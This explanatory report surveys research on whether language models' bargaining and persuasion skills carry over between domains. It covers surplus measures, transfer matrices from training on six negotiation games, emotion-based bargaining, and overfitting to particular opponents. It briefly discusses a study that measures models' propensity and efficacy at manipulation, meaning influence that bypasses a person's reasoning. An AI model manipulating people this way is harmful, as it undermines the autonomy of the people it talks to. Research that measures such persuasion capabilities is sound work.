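# Does negotiation and persuasion skill in language models generalize across domains?

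## What are negotiation and persuasion skill, and what would count as generalizing?

Negotiation is a search by two or more parties for an agreement that each prefers to walking away. Persuasion is influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Large language models can haggle over a price for a buyer or seller, and they can argue for a policy or a purchase in conversation with a person. Any one experiment measures these skills in a handful of settings, or domains, such as the sale of a used car or a chat about health care. The subject matter, the rules, the other party (the counterpart) and the outcome that researchers score all help define a domain. A company choosing a model to bargain on its behalf would like to know whether good results in one domain predict good results in another. So would developers and governments that test models for dangerous powers of persuasion before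 release, because they can try only a few scenarios.

### Bargaining over a price

Suppose a buyer and a seller have only the price left to settle. The seller will accept nothing below 80 and the buyer will pay nothing above 120. These limits are their reservation prices. The range from 80 to 120 is the zone of possible agreement, and its width, 40, is the surplus, the value that a deal creates beyond what the two would have without one. If they settle at 90, the buyer gains 120 − 90 = 30 and the seller gains 90 − 80 = 10, so the buyer's share of the surplus is 30/40 = 0.75. For a buyer's limit *b*, a seller's limit *s* and a price *p*, the buyer's share is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*). *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) scores models this way.

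Share of the surplus alone is a poor measure of skill. If the seller's limit is above the buyer's, no price suits both, and the right outcome is no deal. Bergemann and colleagues built about 35 percent of their scenarios this way, and they also score whether a model respects its own limit and how often a pair reaches agreement. A higher share can come with fewer deals. A bargainer who takes 75 percent of the surplus but closes only 60 percent of feasible deals averages 45 percent of the surplus per feasible negotiation, less than the 47.5 percent averaged by one who takes half and closes 95 percent.

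Each party's reservation price comes from its outside options, meaning what it could do if the talks failed. Negotiation textbooks call the best of these the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". *BATNAs in Negotiation* (Sebenius, 2017) explains that the two parties' BATNAs determine whether a zone of possible agreement exists and where it lies. If the buyer in the example finds another seller offering the same thing at 100, her limit drops to 100, the surplus shrinks to 20, and a price of 90 now gives her only half of it.

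In practice, negotiators with a better alternative usually get a better price too. Sebenius quotes the takeover lawyer Martin Lipton, who estimated that bringing in a rival bidder early gains around 50 percent, while extra skill at the end gains 1 or 2 percent. This is one practitioner's rough guess, but it suggests why experimenters assign the limits themselves. If they didn't, they would mostly be measuring who started in the stronger position.

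Much of the tactical skill in price bargaining concerns the opening offer. Anchoring means making a first offer far in one's own favour so that later offers stay closer to it. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) measures anchoring as the distance between the first offer and the middle of the zone. In the running example the middle is 100, so a buyer who opens at 70 has anchored 30 below it.

### Trading across issues

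When price is the only issue, bargaining can only divide the surplus. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) states formally that once the parties have a deal, their joint gain is the same at every price. Negotiation scholars call this division claiming value. Creating value requires more than one issue, and parties who care about the issues to different degrees. Rowe's MIT course note, *More Terms in Negotiation*, gives the example of a house sale. The seller may have no use for the curtains, which would save the buyer a lot of time, and the buyer may hardly mind a later moving date, which would let the seller stay until the end of the school year.

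Suppose that, in the sale at 90, early payment is worth 12 to the seller and costs the buyer 4. Adding it raises the surplus from 40 to 48. If the price falls to 82 in exchange, the buyer ends with 120 − 82 − 4 = 34 and the seller with 82 − 80 + 12 = 14, so each gains 4. But the buyer's share of the surplus falls from 0.75 to 0.71, so a researcher who scored only shares would give the buyer a lower score for the better deal.

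The opposite mistake is also possible. *Expanding the Pie*, from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, quotes the negotiation teacher Michael Wheeler's warning that 70 percent of a small pie can beat 50 percent of a slightly larger one. For example, 70 percent of 40 is 28, while half of 48 is 24.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of business-school negotiation exercises, defines a party's surplus in general terms as the value it places on the agreement minus its BATNA. The total pie is the sum of the surpluses, and a party's share is its surplus divided by the pie. Creating value increases the pie, and claiming value increases the party's share. A model could be good at one and bad at the other, so "negotiation skill" covers at least two quantities even when the topic and opponent stay the same.

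### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion has no surplus to divide, so it has no natural scale from 0 to 1. *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman, 2022) adopts a standard definition by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, in which persuasion is a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication. The person must also keep some measure of freedom, which excludes coercion.

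Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts of it into trickery, pressure, and influence that bypasses reason, and none of these fits every case. For example, bypassing reason describes hidden influence well, but not guilt trips and nagging, since the target can hardly fail to notice them. People commonly call those manipulative too. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. It separates efficacy, how often influence succeeds, from propensity, how often the model attempts manipulative tactics. Its efficacy measure counts any change of mind, including one that an honest argument caused.

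Success here can mean an attitude effect, which is a change in what people say they think, or a behavioural effect, which is a change in what they do. Both are measured against a control group that did not meet the persuader. Druckman describes a pair of climate experiments in which the two effects went in opposite directions. Messages about risks to health and food raised support for clean-energy policy, but in a parallel experiment messages of this type made people less likely to join a climate advocacy group. The suggested reason is that talk of losses also reminded people how little time and money they had to spare.

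A simple model that treats an attitude as a weighted sum of judgments helps explain why persuasion might stay tied to its topic. Suppose someone rates a housing development +4 for the economy and −2 for the environment, and gives each a weight of 0.5. Their overall attitude is +1. If a message raises the weight on the environment to 0.8 and lowers the weight on the economy to 0.2, without changing either judgment, the attitude becomes 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.8, and the person now opposes the project. The message depends on the project having an environmental drawback, which a different topic may not have.

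### Units of effect

Persuasion studies report their results in different units, which can't be compared directly. Suppose 30 percent of people who talked to a model sign a petition, against 20 percent of the control group. The effect can be reported as a difference of 10 percentage points or as an odds ratio of 1.71, where 1 would mean no effect. The odds ratio is the odds of signing among people who talked to the model (0.30/0.70 = 0.43) divided by the odds in the control group (0.20/0.80 = 0.25).

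The same odds ratio can mean very different numbers of extra signers, depending on how many people would have signed anyway. An odds ratio of 1.71 raises the share who sign from 2 percent to about 3.4 percent, or from 50 percent to about 63 percent.

When researchers measure attitudes on a scale, such as 0 to 100, they often divide the shift in the average by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. A 5-point shift is 0.2 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 25 points, and 0.5 if it is 10. A persuader can therefore move attitudes on two topics by the same number of points, yet have a much larger effect in standard deviations on one topic because people disagreed less about it to begin with.

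### Three meanings of "generalize"

Someone who says that a model's bargaining or persuasion skill generalizes may be making any of three claims.

The claim that skill generalizes may mean that training a model in domain A improves its performance in domain B. The change in B is called transfer, and it can be negative. Domain A is called the donor environment, and its out-transfer is the average change across all other domains. Testing the claim requires comparing how two copies of the same model perform in B, one trained in A and one not.

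Two kinds of training matter most here. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show the model example responses and adjust it to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own responses, a scoring rule grades them, and the adjustment makes high-scoring responses more likely. Bergemann and colleagues used SFT on artificial negotiation transcripts, then a form of RL that compares several attempts at the same task. For example, if the score were the buyer's gain and four attempts at the 80-to-120 sale scored 30, 20, 10 and 0, the average would be 15. Training would then make the moves in the two above-average attempts more likely and those in the other two less likely. SFT can pass on good or bad habits from the examples, and RL reinforces anything that raises the score, including tricks that work on only one opponent, so either method may or may not produce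 a skill that generalizes.

Skill could generalize in the sense that models which do well in domain A also do well in domain B. This is a claim about ranking, and testing it doesn't require training any models. Zhu and colleagues rely on something like this when they pool scenarios and fit a single skill number to each model. Evidence for it requires a good number of models, because three models will fall into the same order in two unrelated domains one time in six by luck, while five will do so one time in 120.

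Generalizing could also mean that a given model moves people, or prices, as much in domain B as in domain A. A weaker version requires only that the effect go in the same direction. Estimating harm requires the stronger version.

These claims are independent of one another, as a small invented example shows. The figures are attitude effects in points on a 0-to-100 scale.

| | Domain A | Domain B | Domain C |
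|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Model Y | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Model Z | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Model Z after training in A | 11 | 2 | 14 |

The three untrained models rank in the same order in A and B, so a campaign that picked its model on results in A would pick the right one for B. But every effect in B is only a third as large, and the training that added 5 points to model Z in A added nothing in B. In C the ranking reverses, but training in A still adds 4 points, and model Y has exactly the same effect as in A. The out-transfer of training in A is the average of its gains in B and C, which are 0 and 4 points. That average is 2 points, which is not the gain in either domain.

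### What can change between settings

Two domains can differ in at least six ways.

- The subject matter may change, from cars to salaries or from taxes to vaccines. Even within politics this matters a great deal. Druckman cites a study of 34 policy questions in which the effect of a party's endorsement ranged from 1 percent, on police body cameras, to 15 percent, on auditing the Federal Reserve.
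- So may the structure of the game: how many issues are open, how many rounds the parties have, whether any deal is possible. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) varies the counterpart's urgency while holding reservation prices fixed, which separates a response to time pressure from a response to a larger or smaller surplus. *LLM Rationalis?* compares free conversation with an exchange of bare offers.
- In negotiation the counterpart may be a copy of the same model, a stronger model or a trained human being, and each may answer an aggressive opening differently.
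- Persuasion has an audience, which can differ in country, in how firmly people already hold their views, and in how much effort they put into weighing an argument.
- The outcome that researchers measure may change even when the conversation does not. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) scores the same negotiations on how often they end in agreement, how many rounds they take, how much of the possible surplus they realize, and how much is left after a charge for delay. At a charge of 5 percent a round, a surplus of 40 that takes six rounds to reach is worth about 29.
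- Finally, a laboratory differs from ordinary use. Participants in the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues who talked to the model had to exchange at least five turns with it. A person at home can close the window after one, or go and read the other side.

Several of these often change together, which makes differences in results hard to explain. Druckman compares two experiments that exposed people to opposing political views. On Twitter, Republicans who saw liberal messages became more conservative, while similar exposure on Facebook did not change political opinions. The experiments differed in more than platform. The Twitter participants were paid to follow an account, the Facebook participants had responded to a nudge to subscribe to a news outlet, and the messages came from different sources. Druckman guesses that volume mattered most, since the Twitter group received 24 messages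 a day.

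## Does training in one bargaining game improve play in others?

Training in one bargaining game sometimes improves play in another, but mainly when the two games are nearly the same. In the most complete test, Hua, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained a separate copy of one small language model on each of six bargaining games, then tested every copy on all six (*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, 2026). Because the copies started out identical, the tests measure transfer directly.

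### The six games

In two of the games, the players divide a pile of goods. In Deal-or-No-Deal, the goods are books, hats and balls. The whole pile is worth 10 points to each player, but the values of the individual items are private and differ between the players. In CaSiNo, two campers divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. A package is worth 5, 4 or 3 points to a camper, depending on how that camper privately ranks the three goods. Both games favour a player who finds out what the other side wants and concedes the goods they value least themselves.

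Two more games are about price alone. In Craigslist a buyer and a seller haggle over one item from an online listing. In Marketplace the model always plays the buyer, and a price that suits both sides always exists.

In Job Interview, the most complex of the six, a worker and a recruiter negotiate salary, weekly holiday, position, workplace and company, with about 10,000 possible contracts. In Calendar, an assistant schedules a meeting between its user and someone whose preferences over time slots oppose the user's.

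The model receives one score between 0 and 1 when a game ends, with no credit for good moves along the way. A game that runs out of time scores 0. In the two price games, a buyer's score is the share of the price range that the buyer wins, limited to between 0 and 1. The range in Marketplace is between the two reservation prices, and in Craigslist it is between the buyer's target and the listing price. For example, if a Craigslist listing is $275 and the target is $209, a buyer who pays $242 scores 0.5. In Calendar, booking the user's favourite of the slots when both people are free scores 1, and booking the least favourite scores 0, the same as running out of time.

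The other three games adjust the score for how hard the scenario was. Hua and colleagues first work out a reference point *m*, a good but fair result for that player in that scenario. For the two division games, they consider only splits that waste nothing and leave neither player preferring the other's pile, and take the best of these for the player in question. For Job Interview, they take the contract that makes the worse-off side as well off as possible. If a player achieves a fraction *z* of the maximum, the score is

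[σ((*z* − *m*)/0.2) − σ(−*m*/0.2)] / [σ((1 − *m*)/0.2) − σ(−*m*/0.2)],

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve. A player who achieves *z* = 0.6 scores 0.64 if the reference point is 0.5, but only 0.35 if it is 0.8. This is a sensible way to train, but it means that a gain of 0.05 in Deal-or-No-Deal and a gain of 0.05 in Marketplace measure different things, and any average over the six games mixes them.

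The base model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and already follows instructions. Hua and colleagues trained it for at most 200 steps per game with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. PPO alone failed on Craigslist because the base model almost never opened with a low offer, and RL can only reinforce moves that a model sometimes makes. For both price games, the researchers therefore used SFT on example negotiations before applying PPO.

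### The transfer matrix

Each row of this table is one copy of the model. The number in brackets is the change from the base model, and bold type marks the game that the copy trained on.

| Trained on | Deal-or-No-Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job Interview | Calendar | Marketplace | Out-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 0.583 | 0.476 | 0.318 | 0.479 | 0.301 | 0.174 | |
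| Deal-or-No-Deal | **0.656 (+0.073)** | 0.491 (+0.015) | 0.282 (−0.036) | 0.481 (+0.002) | 0.370 (+0.069) | 0.150 (−0.024) | +0.005 |
| CaSiNo | 0.597 (+0.014) | **0.503 (+0.027)** | 0.309 (−0.009) | 0.463 (−0.016) | 0.331 (+0.030) | 0.168 (−0.006) | +0.003 |
| Craigslist | 0.564 (−0.019) | 0.494 (+0.018) | **0.583 (+0.265)** | 0.447 (−0.032) | 0.266 (−0.035) | 0.491 (+0.317) | +0.050 |
| Job Interview | 0.610 (+0.027) | 0.511 (+0.035) | 0.328 (+0.010) | **0.594 (+0.115)** | 0.373 (+0.072) | 0.161 (−0.013) | +0.026 |
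| Calendar | 0.607 (+0.024) | 0.474 (−0.002) | 0.167 (−0.151) | 0.311 (−0.168) | **0.540 (+0.239)** | 0.172 (−0.002) | −0.060 |
| Marketplace | 0.558 (−0.025) | 0.464 (−0.012) | 0.502 (+0.184) | 0.371 (−0.108) | 0.268 (−0.033) | **0.838 (+0.664)** | +0.001 |

The Job Interview row shows that training on job interviews changed the other five scores by +0.027, +0.035, +0.010, +0.072 and −0.013. The out-transfer is the average of these changes, +0.026.

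Every copy improved at the game it was trained on, by 0.23 on average. The 30 changes in other games average only +0.004, and 17 of them are negative. Most of the gains in other games came from training on Craigslist, which raised Marketplace scores by 0.317, and training on Marketplace, which raised Craigslist scores by 0.184. The other 28 changes average −0.013.

Training on either price game led to large gains in the other. Training on Craigslist improved the model's play in Marketplace by 48 percent as much as training on Marketplace itself, and training on Marketplace improved its play in Craigslist by 69 percent as much as training on Craigslist. The games differ in interface, counterpart behavior and how the researchers set the ends of the price range. But a buyer in either game does well by opening low and raising its offer slowly, and the base model did neither.

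Much of this transfer seems to come from imitation rather than RL. Hua and colleagues also report scores for a copy that had only imitated Craigslist examples, with no PPO. It scored 0.444 on Marketplace, 0.270 above the base model, as well as 0.586 on Deal-or-No-Deal, 0.502 on CaSiNo, 0.456 on Job Interview and 0.375 on Calendar. Its out-transfer was +0.070, compared with +0.050 for the full Craigslist specialist, which was also trained with PPO. PPO raised the Craigslist score from 0.397 to 0.583 and the Marketplace score slightly, but scores in the other four games fell, most of all in Calendar (from 0.375 to 0.266).

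Out-transfer also hides how much the effects vary between games. Craigslist has the highest out-transfer of the six donors, but its average effect on the four games other than Marketplace is −0.017. Marketplace looks neutral at +0.001 only because a gain of 0.184 on Craigslist offsets a loss of 0.108 on Job Interview and smaller losses elsewhere. Its average effect outside Craigslist is −0.045. The Marketplace-trained copy improved the most in its own game, from 0.174 to 0.838, so becoming very good at one bargaining game evidently doesn't make a model good at bargaining in general.

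Job Interview is the best game to train on for broad transfer, which Hua and colleagues attribute to its range of issues. They conclude from the full set of results that transfer follows the structure of the game. That fits the two price games very well but the two division games less well. Training on CaSiNo raised the Deal-or-No-Deal score by only 0.014, less than training on Job Interview (0.027) or even Calendar (0.024), which has no goods to divide. CaSiNo is also a limited test of transfer because there was little to gain. Training on CaSiNo itself added just 0.027, and the model trained on Job Interview scored slightly higher on CaSiNo (0.511) than the model trained on CaSiNo (0.503).

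Training on one game can also hurt play in dissimilar ones. Training on Calendar lowered the Craigslist score by 0.151, roughly half the base model's score, and the Job Interview score by 0.168. The Calendar-trained model had learned to turn down feasible meetings that served its user badly. This habit may lose it deals in games where a mediocre agreement is better than none, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

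Many of the smaller numbers are probably noise. Hua and colleagues repeated each evaluation several times and report the standard deviation of the results. One can combine the spread for a trained copy with the spread for the base model and compare the total with the change. By that test twelve of the 30 changes are smaller than the noise:

- Deal-or-No-Deal training: the effects on CaSiNo and Job Interview.
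- CaSiNo training: every effect except the one on Calendar.
- Craigslist training: the effects on Deal-or-No-Deal and Job Interview.
- Job Interview training: the effect on Craigslist.
- Calendar training: the effects on CaSiNo and Marketplace.
- Marketplace training: the effect on CaSiNo.

The paper also gives two spreads for the base model on Marketplace, 0.003 and 0.026. Under the larger one, none of the small changes in the Marketplace column can be distinguished from noise. The transfers to other games of +0.005, +0.003 and +0.001 are indistinguishable from zero, while Job Interview's +0.026 is about three times its combined spread. All the changes of 0.1 or more are far larger than their spreads.

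These spreads come from retesting the same trained copy, so they leave out differences between training runs on the same game, and RL runs can differ considerably. The results also come from a single 4-billion-parameter model. A larger model might already open low and protect its reservation price without training, which could shrink the gains between the price games. It might also be better at telling games apart, so the losses could be smaller too.

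### Training one model on all six games in turn

If training on one game can worsen play in another, the order of training should matter for a model that has to learn them all. Hua and colleagues tested this by training one model on all six games in turn, with a round of PPO on each. They started from the copy already trained to imitate Craigslist examples. After each round they kept the version with the best average over the games tracked so far, which gives some protection against forgetting.

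They used the transfer matrix to choose one training order. Calendar went first because training on it later could have damaged the model's Craigslist and Job Interview skills. CaSiNo and Deal-or-No-Deal followed. Craigslist came directly before Marketplace because transfer was stronger from Craigslist to Marketplace than the other way around. Job Interview went last because training on other games tended to erode the model's skill at it. For comparison, they also tested the reverse order and a random one: Craigslist, Job Interview, Deal-or-No-Deal, CaSiNo, Calendar, Marketplace.

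| Game | Starting model | Order chosen from the matrix | Random order | Reverse of the chosen order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | 0.586 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.622 |
| CaSiNo | 0.502 | 0.482 | 0.465 | 0.443 |
| Craigslist | 0.397 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.497 |
| Job Interview | 0.456 | 0.538 | 0.478 | 0.471 |
| Calendar | 0.375 | 0.742 | 0.541 | 0.641 |
| Marketplace | 0.444 | 0.803 | 0.783 | 0.698 |
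| Average | 0.460 | 0.627 | 0.585 | 0.562 |

(The paper gives the random order's average as 0.584 in one place and 0.578 in another. The six scores average 0.585.)

The chosen order had the highest average, 0.627. This is slightly above the 0.619 that the six specialists average when each plays only its own game, and in the range of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 on these games. All three orders beat the starting model, even the reverse order, which did so by 0.10, but the order determined how much of the training the model retained.

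Job Interview is the clearest case of forgetting. A specialist scores 0.594 on it, but when Job Interview came first and five other games followed, the final model scored 0.471, only 0.015 above where it started. Results were worse on CaSiNo, where the model finished below its starting score of 0.502 in all three training orders, although each included a round of training on CaSiNo.

Calendar showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.742 when it came first and only 0.641 when it came last, so recent practice can't explain its high score. Hua and colleagues also recorded scores during the chosen sequence. Calendar scored 0.621 after its own round, then rose to 0.733 after CaSiNo and 0.758 after Deal-or-No-Deal with no further Calendar training, before slipping to 0.692 by the end. (These come from a smaller set of test scenarios than the final scores.) There were signs of this rise in the matrix,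 where both division games had raised Calendar's score.

In other respects, the matrix predicted the sequence's results poorly. Calendar was put first because training on it had lowered the Craigslist score by 0.151 in the matrix. Yet after the Calendar round, the Craigslist score was 0.614, higher than the Craigslist specialist's 0.583. The CaSiNo and Deal-or-No-Deal rounds then lowered the sequence model's score to 0.489, although the matrix shows losses of only 0.009 and 0.036 from those games. The difference between test sets could explain some of this. But the model in the sequence had also started with Craigslist examples, unlike the models in the matrix's Calendar, CaSiNo and Deal-or-No-Deal rows. How training on one game affects another presumably depends on what the model can already do, which a matrix measured from one starting point won't capture.

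The experiment is good evidence that the order of the games matters. It is weaker evidence that the matrix is the right way to choose an order, because Hua and colleagues tried only three of the 720 possible orders of the six games.

The amount of forgetting is a little surprising, because other research suggests that RL preserves old skills fairly well. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared dozens of models trained with RL and with SFT, on three language tasks and a robotics task. For the same improvement on the new task, the RL models lost less of their earlier abilities. The loss closely tracked how far training had shifted the model's output probabilities on the new task, and RL shifted them less. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which trains a reasoning model on one domain after another, offers a reason. In RL the model learns from its own output, so old behaviour keeps appearing in the training data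 as long as it still earns reward, whereas in SFT the old examples are gone once training on the new domain begins.

That argument depends on old behaviour still being useful, or at least harmless, in the new domain. *Nemotron-Cascade* also keeps the prompts of its domains as distinct as possible. The six bargaining games, however, use similar prompts and similar moves, such as proposing, accepting and rejecting, and the best use of those moves differs from game to game. A model that learns in Marketplace to concede slowly on a single number may do the same in a job interview, where trading one term for another would work better.

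### Learning from six teachers at once

A small model can keep most of these skills at once if it doesn't learn them one after another. Hua and colleagues showed this with a second method, distillation from several teachers. A student model plays the games itself, and at each step training moves its word probabilities closer to those of the teacher that specializes in that game. Training mixes the games and gives the student more practice on those where it is still far behind.

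After 60 steps, the student's average score had risen from 0.460 to 0.597, compared with 0.619 for the specialists. The six-game sequence reached 0.627 after 480 steps of PPO. On Job Interview, the student scored 0.551, higher than any of the three sequences. It scored slightly higher than its teachers on Deal-or-No-Deal (0.664) and Calendar (0.564), but the differences were smaller than the noise.

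Hua and colleagues report that the student closed 92.6 percent of the gap to its teachers. This figure excludes CaSiNo, where the student began only 0.001 behind its teacher, and results above 100 percent in two games offset 69 percent in Job Interview. Capping each game at 100 percent lowers the figure to 84.5 percent. Extra practice on the lagging games made little difference, since training on an equal mixture of the same five games gave an average of 0.594.

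### Debt, surgery, rescue and bedtime

A second transfer matrix comes from *EmoDistill*, in which Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a quite different kind of training. They taught a 7-billion-parameter model to use emotion as a bargaining tool in four scenarios, each a negotiation over one number. A creditor negotiates with a debtor over when a debt will be paid, a hospital scheduler with a patient over the wait for surgery, a rescue coordinator with an injured survivor over the wait for help, and a home assistant with a student over bedtime. An earlier paper, *EmoMAS*, describes the scenarios in more detail.

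Long and colleagues had a larger model conduct 8,000 negotiations per scenario type with randomly chosen emotions. They used these records to train a selector that picks one of 28 emotions at each turn. They then taught the 7-billion-parameter model to put the chosen emotion into words, first by imitating the best quarter of the recorded turns and then by using an AI judge's score for each turn. The final score measures how far the agreement moved from the counterpart's opening position toward the agent's target, as a percentage of the distance between the two. A failed negotiation scores 0.

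| Trained on | Debt | Disaster | Hospital | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (7B model) | 8.8 | 37.9 | 40.3 | 15.0 |
| Debt | **72.2** | 25.0 | 25.0 | 9.8 |
| Disaster | 57.5 | **30.0** | 25.0 | 30.0 |
| Hospital | 64.3 | 20.0 | **45.0** | 5.0 |
| Student | 56.3 | 16.8 | 35.6 | **52.6** |

Long and colleagues compare the trained models with the larger untrained model across domains. The first row here instead shows the 7-billion-parameter model before training, because that is the model they trained.

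Training on any of the four scenarios raised scores on the debt scenario, by 48 to 56 points for the three models trained on other scenarios. In the other three scenarios, training on a different scenario lowered scores in eight of nine cases. Training on disaster rescue even lowered the model's score on disaster rescue itself.

These scores are very rough. Each comes from 20 test negotiations, many of them all or nothing, so a score of 25.0 typically means five complete wins and fifteen zeros. Such a score has a standard error of about 10 points. Most of the losses could therefore be chance, but the gains on debt are too large for that.

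Debt scores improved so much partly because the trained models reached more deals. The untrained model reached a deal in only 25 percent of its debt negotiations, while the models trained on other scenarios did so in 75 to 100 percent. Long and colleagues conclude that the ability to reach agreement transfers better than the ability to get a good one, though the debt deals also got better. The emotional prompts, which the untrained model didn't have, may also have contributed. When Long and colleagues gave the larger model a random emotion at each turn, without any training, its debt score rose from 5.0 to 40.6.

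They also suggest that models learn to push in one direction, but the results don't fit this explanation. The creditor in the debt scenario and the home assistant in the student scenario want a smaller number than their counterpart first proposes, while the hospital scheduler and the disaster rescue coordinator want a larger one. If the explanation were right, debt and student training should help each other, and so should hospital and disaster training. But the hospital model did better on debt than the student model did, and the hospital and disaster models each scored below the untrained model on the other's scenario. Training on one scenario can fail to help with another even when the agent wants to raise a single number in both, which is a reason not to read too much into the success of the price games.

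### How much depends on the starting model

The debt result suggests that transfer looks largest where the untrained model could hardly play at all. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) provide a more extreme example in *SPIRAL*. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, which has no instruction tuning, by having each play against itself in one of three games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a tiny form of poker), or a bargaining game called Simple Negotiation. They then tested the copies against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

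The untrained base model won 15.6 percent of its Simple Negotiation games. Training on noughts and crosses raised this to 30.5 percent, and training on poker raised it to 28.7 percent. Each gain was more than half the gain from training on the negotiation game itself, which raised the win rate to 39.1 percent. This looks like surprising transfer, since noughts and crosses involves no bargaining. Negotiation training helped much less with the other two games. It raised the win rate at noughts and crosses from 17.5 to 27.7 percent, barely above the 24.5 percent of a player who moves at random, and lowered the win rate at poker from 21.5 to 16.8 percent.

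A dice game that none of the copies had trained on helps to explain the gains. The base model won 0.2 percent of these games, while all three specialists and an instruction-tuned model with no game training won about 98 percent. The base model probably lost because it couldn't follow the rules or give its moves in the right form, and practice at any game fixes that. The instruction-tuned model also won 46.2 percent of its Simple Negotiation games, more than the copy trained only on that game. Hua and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model, which already had these basic skills, and they found very little transfer outside the price games.

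## Does a trained negotiator cope with new opponents and new goods?

Changing the opponent or the goods while keeping the rules is a smaller change than switching to a new game. Trained negotiators have often kept much of their improvement when facing opponents they had not trained against, though some had learned habits that worked on only one kind of opponent. There is less evidence about new goods, and it comes from easy tests.

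### Four sellers and two unfamiliar buyers

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, used the same form of RL as Bergemann and colleagues to train four of Google's Gemma 4 models, with 2.3, 4.5, 12 and 31 billion parameters, as sellers. During training, the sellers faced two OpenAI models as buyers, GPT-5.4-mini in 80 percent of negotiations and GPT-5.5 in the rest. In the tests, they faced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, neither of which appeared in training.

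Each negotiation covers a contract with 7 to 10 terms. The parties want opposite things on some terms, such as price. Each side has its own preferred option on other terms, which leaves room for trades. A deal's value to the seller ranges from 0 for the seller's worst possible contract to 1 for its best.

The reward is this value if the parties agree and −0.3 if they don't. The seller also loses up to 0.05 for turns that the software can't read, and up to 0.05 for continuing past the ninth of twelve rounds. For example, a seller that closes a deal worth 0.60 in the twelfth round, with one unreadable turn out of twelve, earns 0.60 − 0.05 − 0.004 = 0.546. Since no deal always earns a lower reward than the worst contract, the seller never has a reason to walk away. The test score leaves out the two small penalties.

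The test combines 64 sets of random preferences, nine products and two buyers, which makes 1,152 negotiations. Every seller plays all of them before and after training, and Tabacof and Joglekar compare the results scenario by scenario. This makes small gains much easier to detect because some scenarios are harder than others. For example, if a seller's score rises from 0.70 to 0.75 in an easy scenario and from 0.30 to 0.35 in a hard one, the scores differ widely but the gain is 0.05 in both.

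At the standard learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, the gains were 0.001, 0.023, 0.063 and 0.078, in order of model size, smallest first. All but the first are statistically clear. At triple that rate, the gains were 0.037, 0.089, 0.076 and 0.080. At comparable early points in training, the higher rate beat the standard one at every size, by 0.032 to 0.081. With about twice as many steps at the standard rate, the 12B and 31B sellers caught up, but the two smaller ones did not.

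Training at the standard rate barely changed the smallest seller, so its failure to improve is weak evidence about small models. Before concluding that a skill does not transfer, researchers should check that the model learned it. The apparent trend with size is also uncertain, because Tabacof and Joglekar trained each seller only once per rate and the two smaller models have a different architecture.

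The sellers made all these gains against new buyers, so some of what they learned carried over. How much skill they lost in the switch to new buyers is unknown, because there is no matching test against the buyers they trained with.

### A gain that came from one buyer

Tabacof and Joglekar also trained a copy of the smallest seller at ten times the standard rate. Its average score against two opponents rose by 0.050, more than that of the copy trained at triple the rate. The rise came from a gain of 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same model family as its training buyers. Its score against Claude Sonnet 5 fell by 0.012, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

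The scores against each buyer, worked out from the averages and the gaps between buyers in the paper, make the problem plain:

| 2.3B seller | Average | Against GPT-5.6-Terra | Against Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Tripled rate | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Ten times the rate | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

The last seller has the best average but does the worst of the three against Claude. The average also depends on how often each buyer appears. The gain would have been about 0.100 if nine in ten test negotiations had been with Terra, and about zero if nine in ten had been with Claude.

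This seller had learned to refuse concessions. After training, it closed 87.6 percent of its negotiations, down from 93.9 percent, but the average value of its deals rose from 0.47 to 0.58. When it failed to reach a deal, it repeated the same refusal for all twelve turns. Tabacof and Joglekar conclude that this stubbornness worked against the GPT buyers but not against the Claude buyer. The seller's writing had also deteriorated. Stray code appeared in 91.6 percent of its turns, and more than half of its turns began with "I appreciate".

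The experiment used only one buyer from each family, so it can't show whether the family matters or just the individual model. Higher rates also don't always lead to this kind of overfitting. The 31B seller trained at the tripled rate did equally well against both buyers, although by the paper's measure training had changed its output probabilities more than the stubborn seller's.

### Overfitting or a harder opponent?

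*IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measures overfitting to an opponent as the average score against the training opponent minus the average score against new ones. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model to play the division game Deal-or-No-Deal against a fixed opponent of the same size. The trained model reached agreement with that opponent in 89.7 percent of games, but in 79.4 percent with GLM-5.2 and 59.6 percent with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The deals it reached gave it an average of 76 percent of the pile's total value against the training opponent, but 32 percent against DeepSeek.

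Part of that drop is due to DeepSeek, which fails to agree even with a copy of itself in a quarter of games. But GLM-5.2 reaches agreement with DeepSeek in 84.4 percent of games, so DeepSeek is unlikely to explain the whole drop. A second model, which trained against DeepSeek, did as well with the unfamiliar GLM-5.2 (88.4 percent) as with DeepSeek (86.4 percent).

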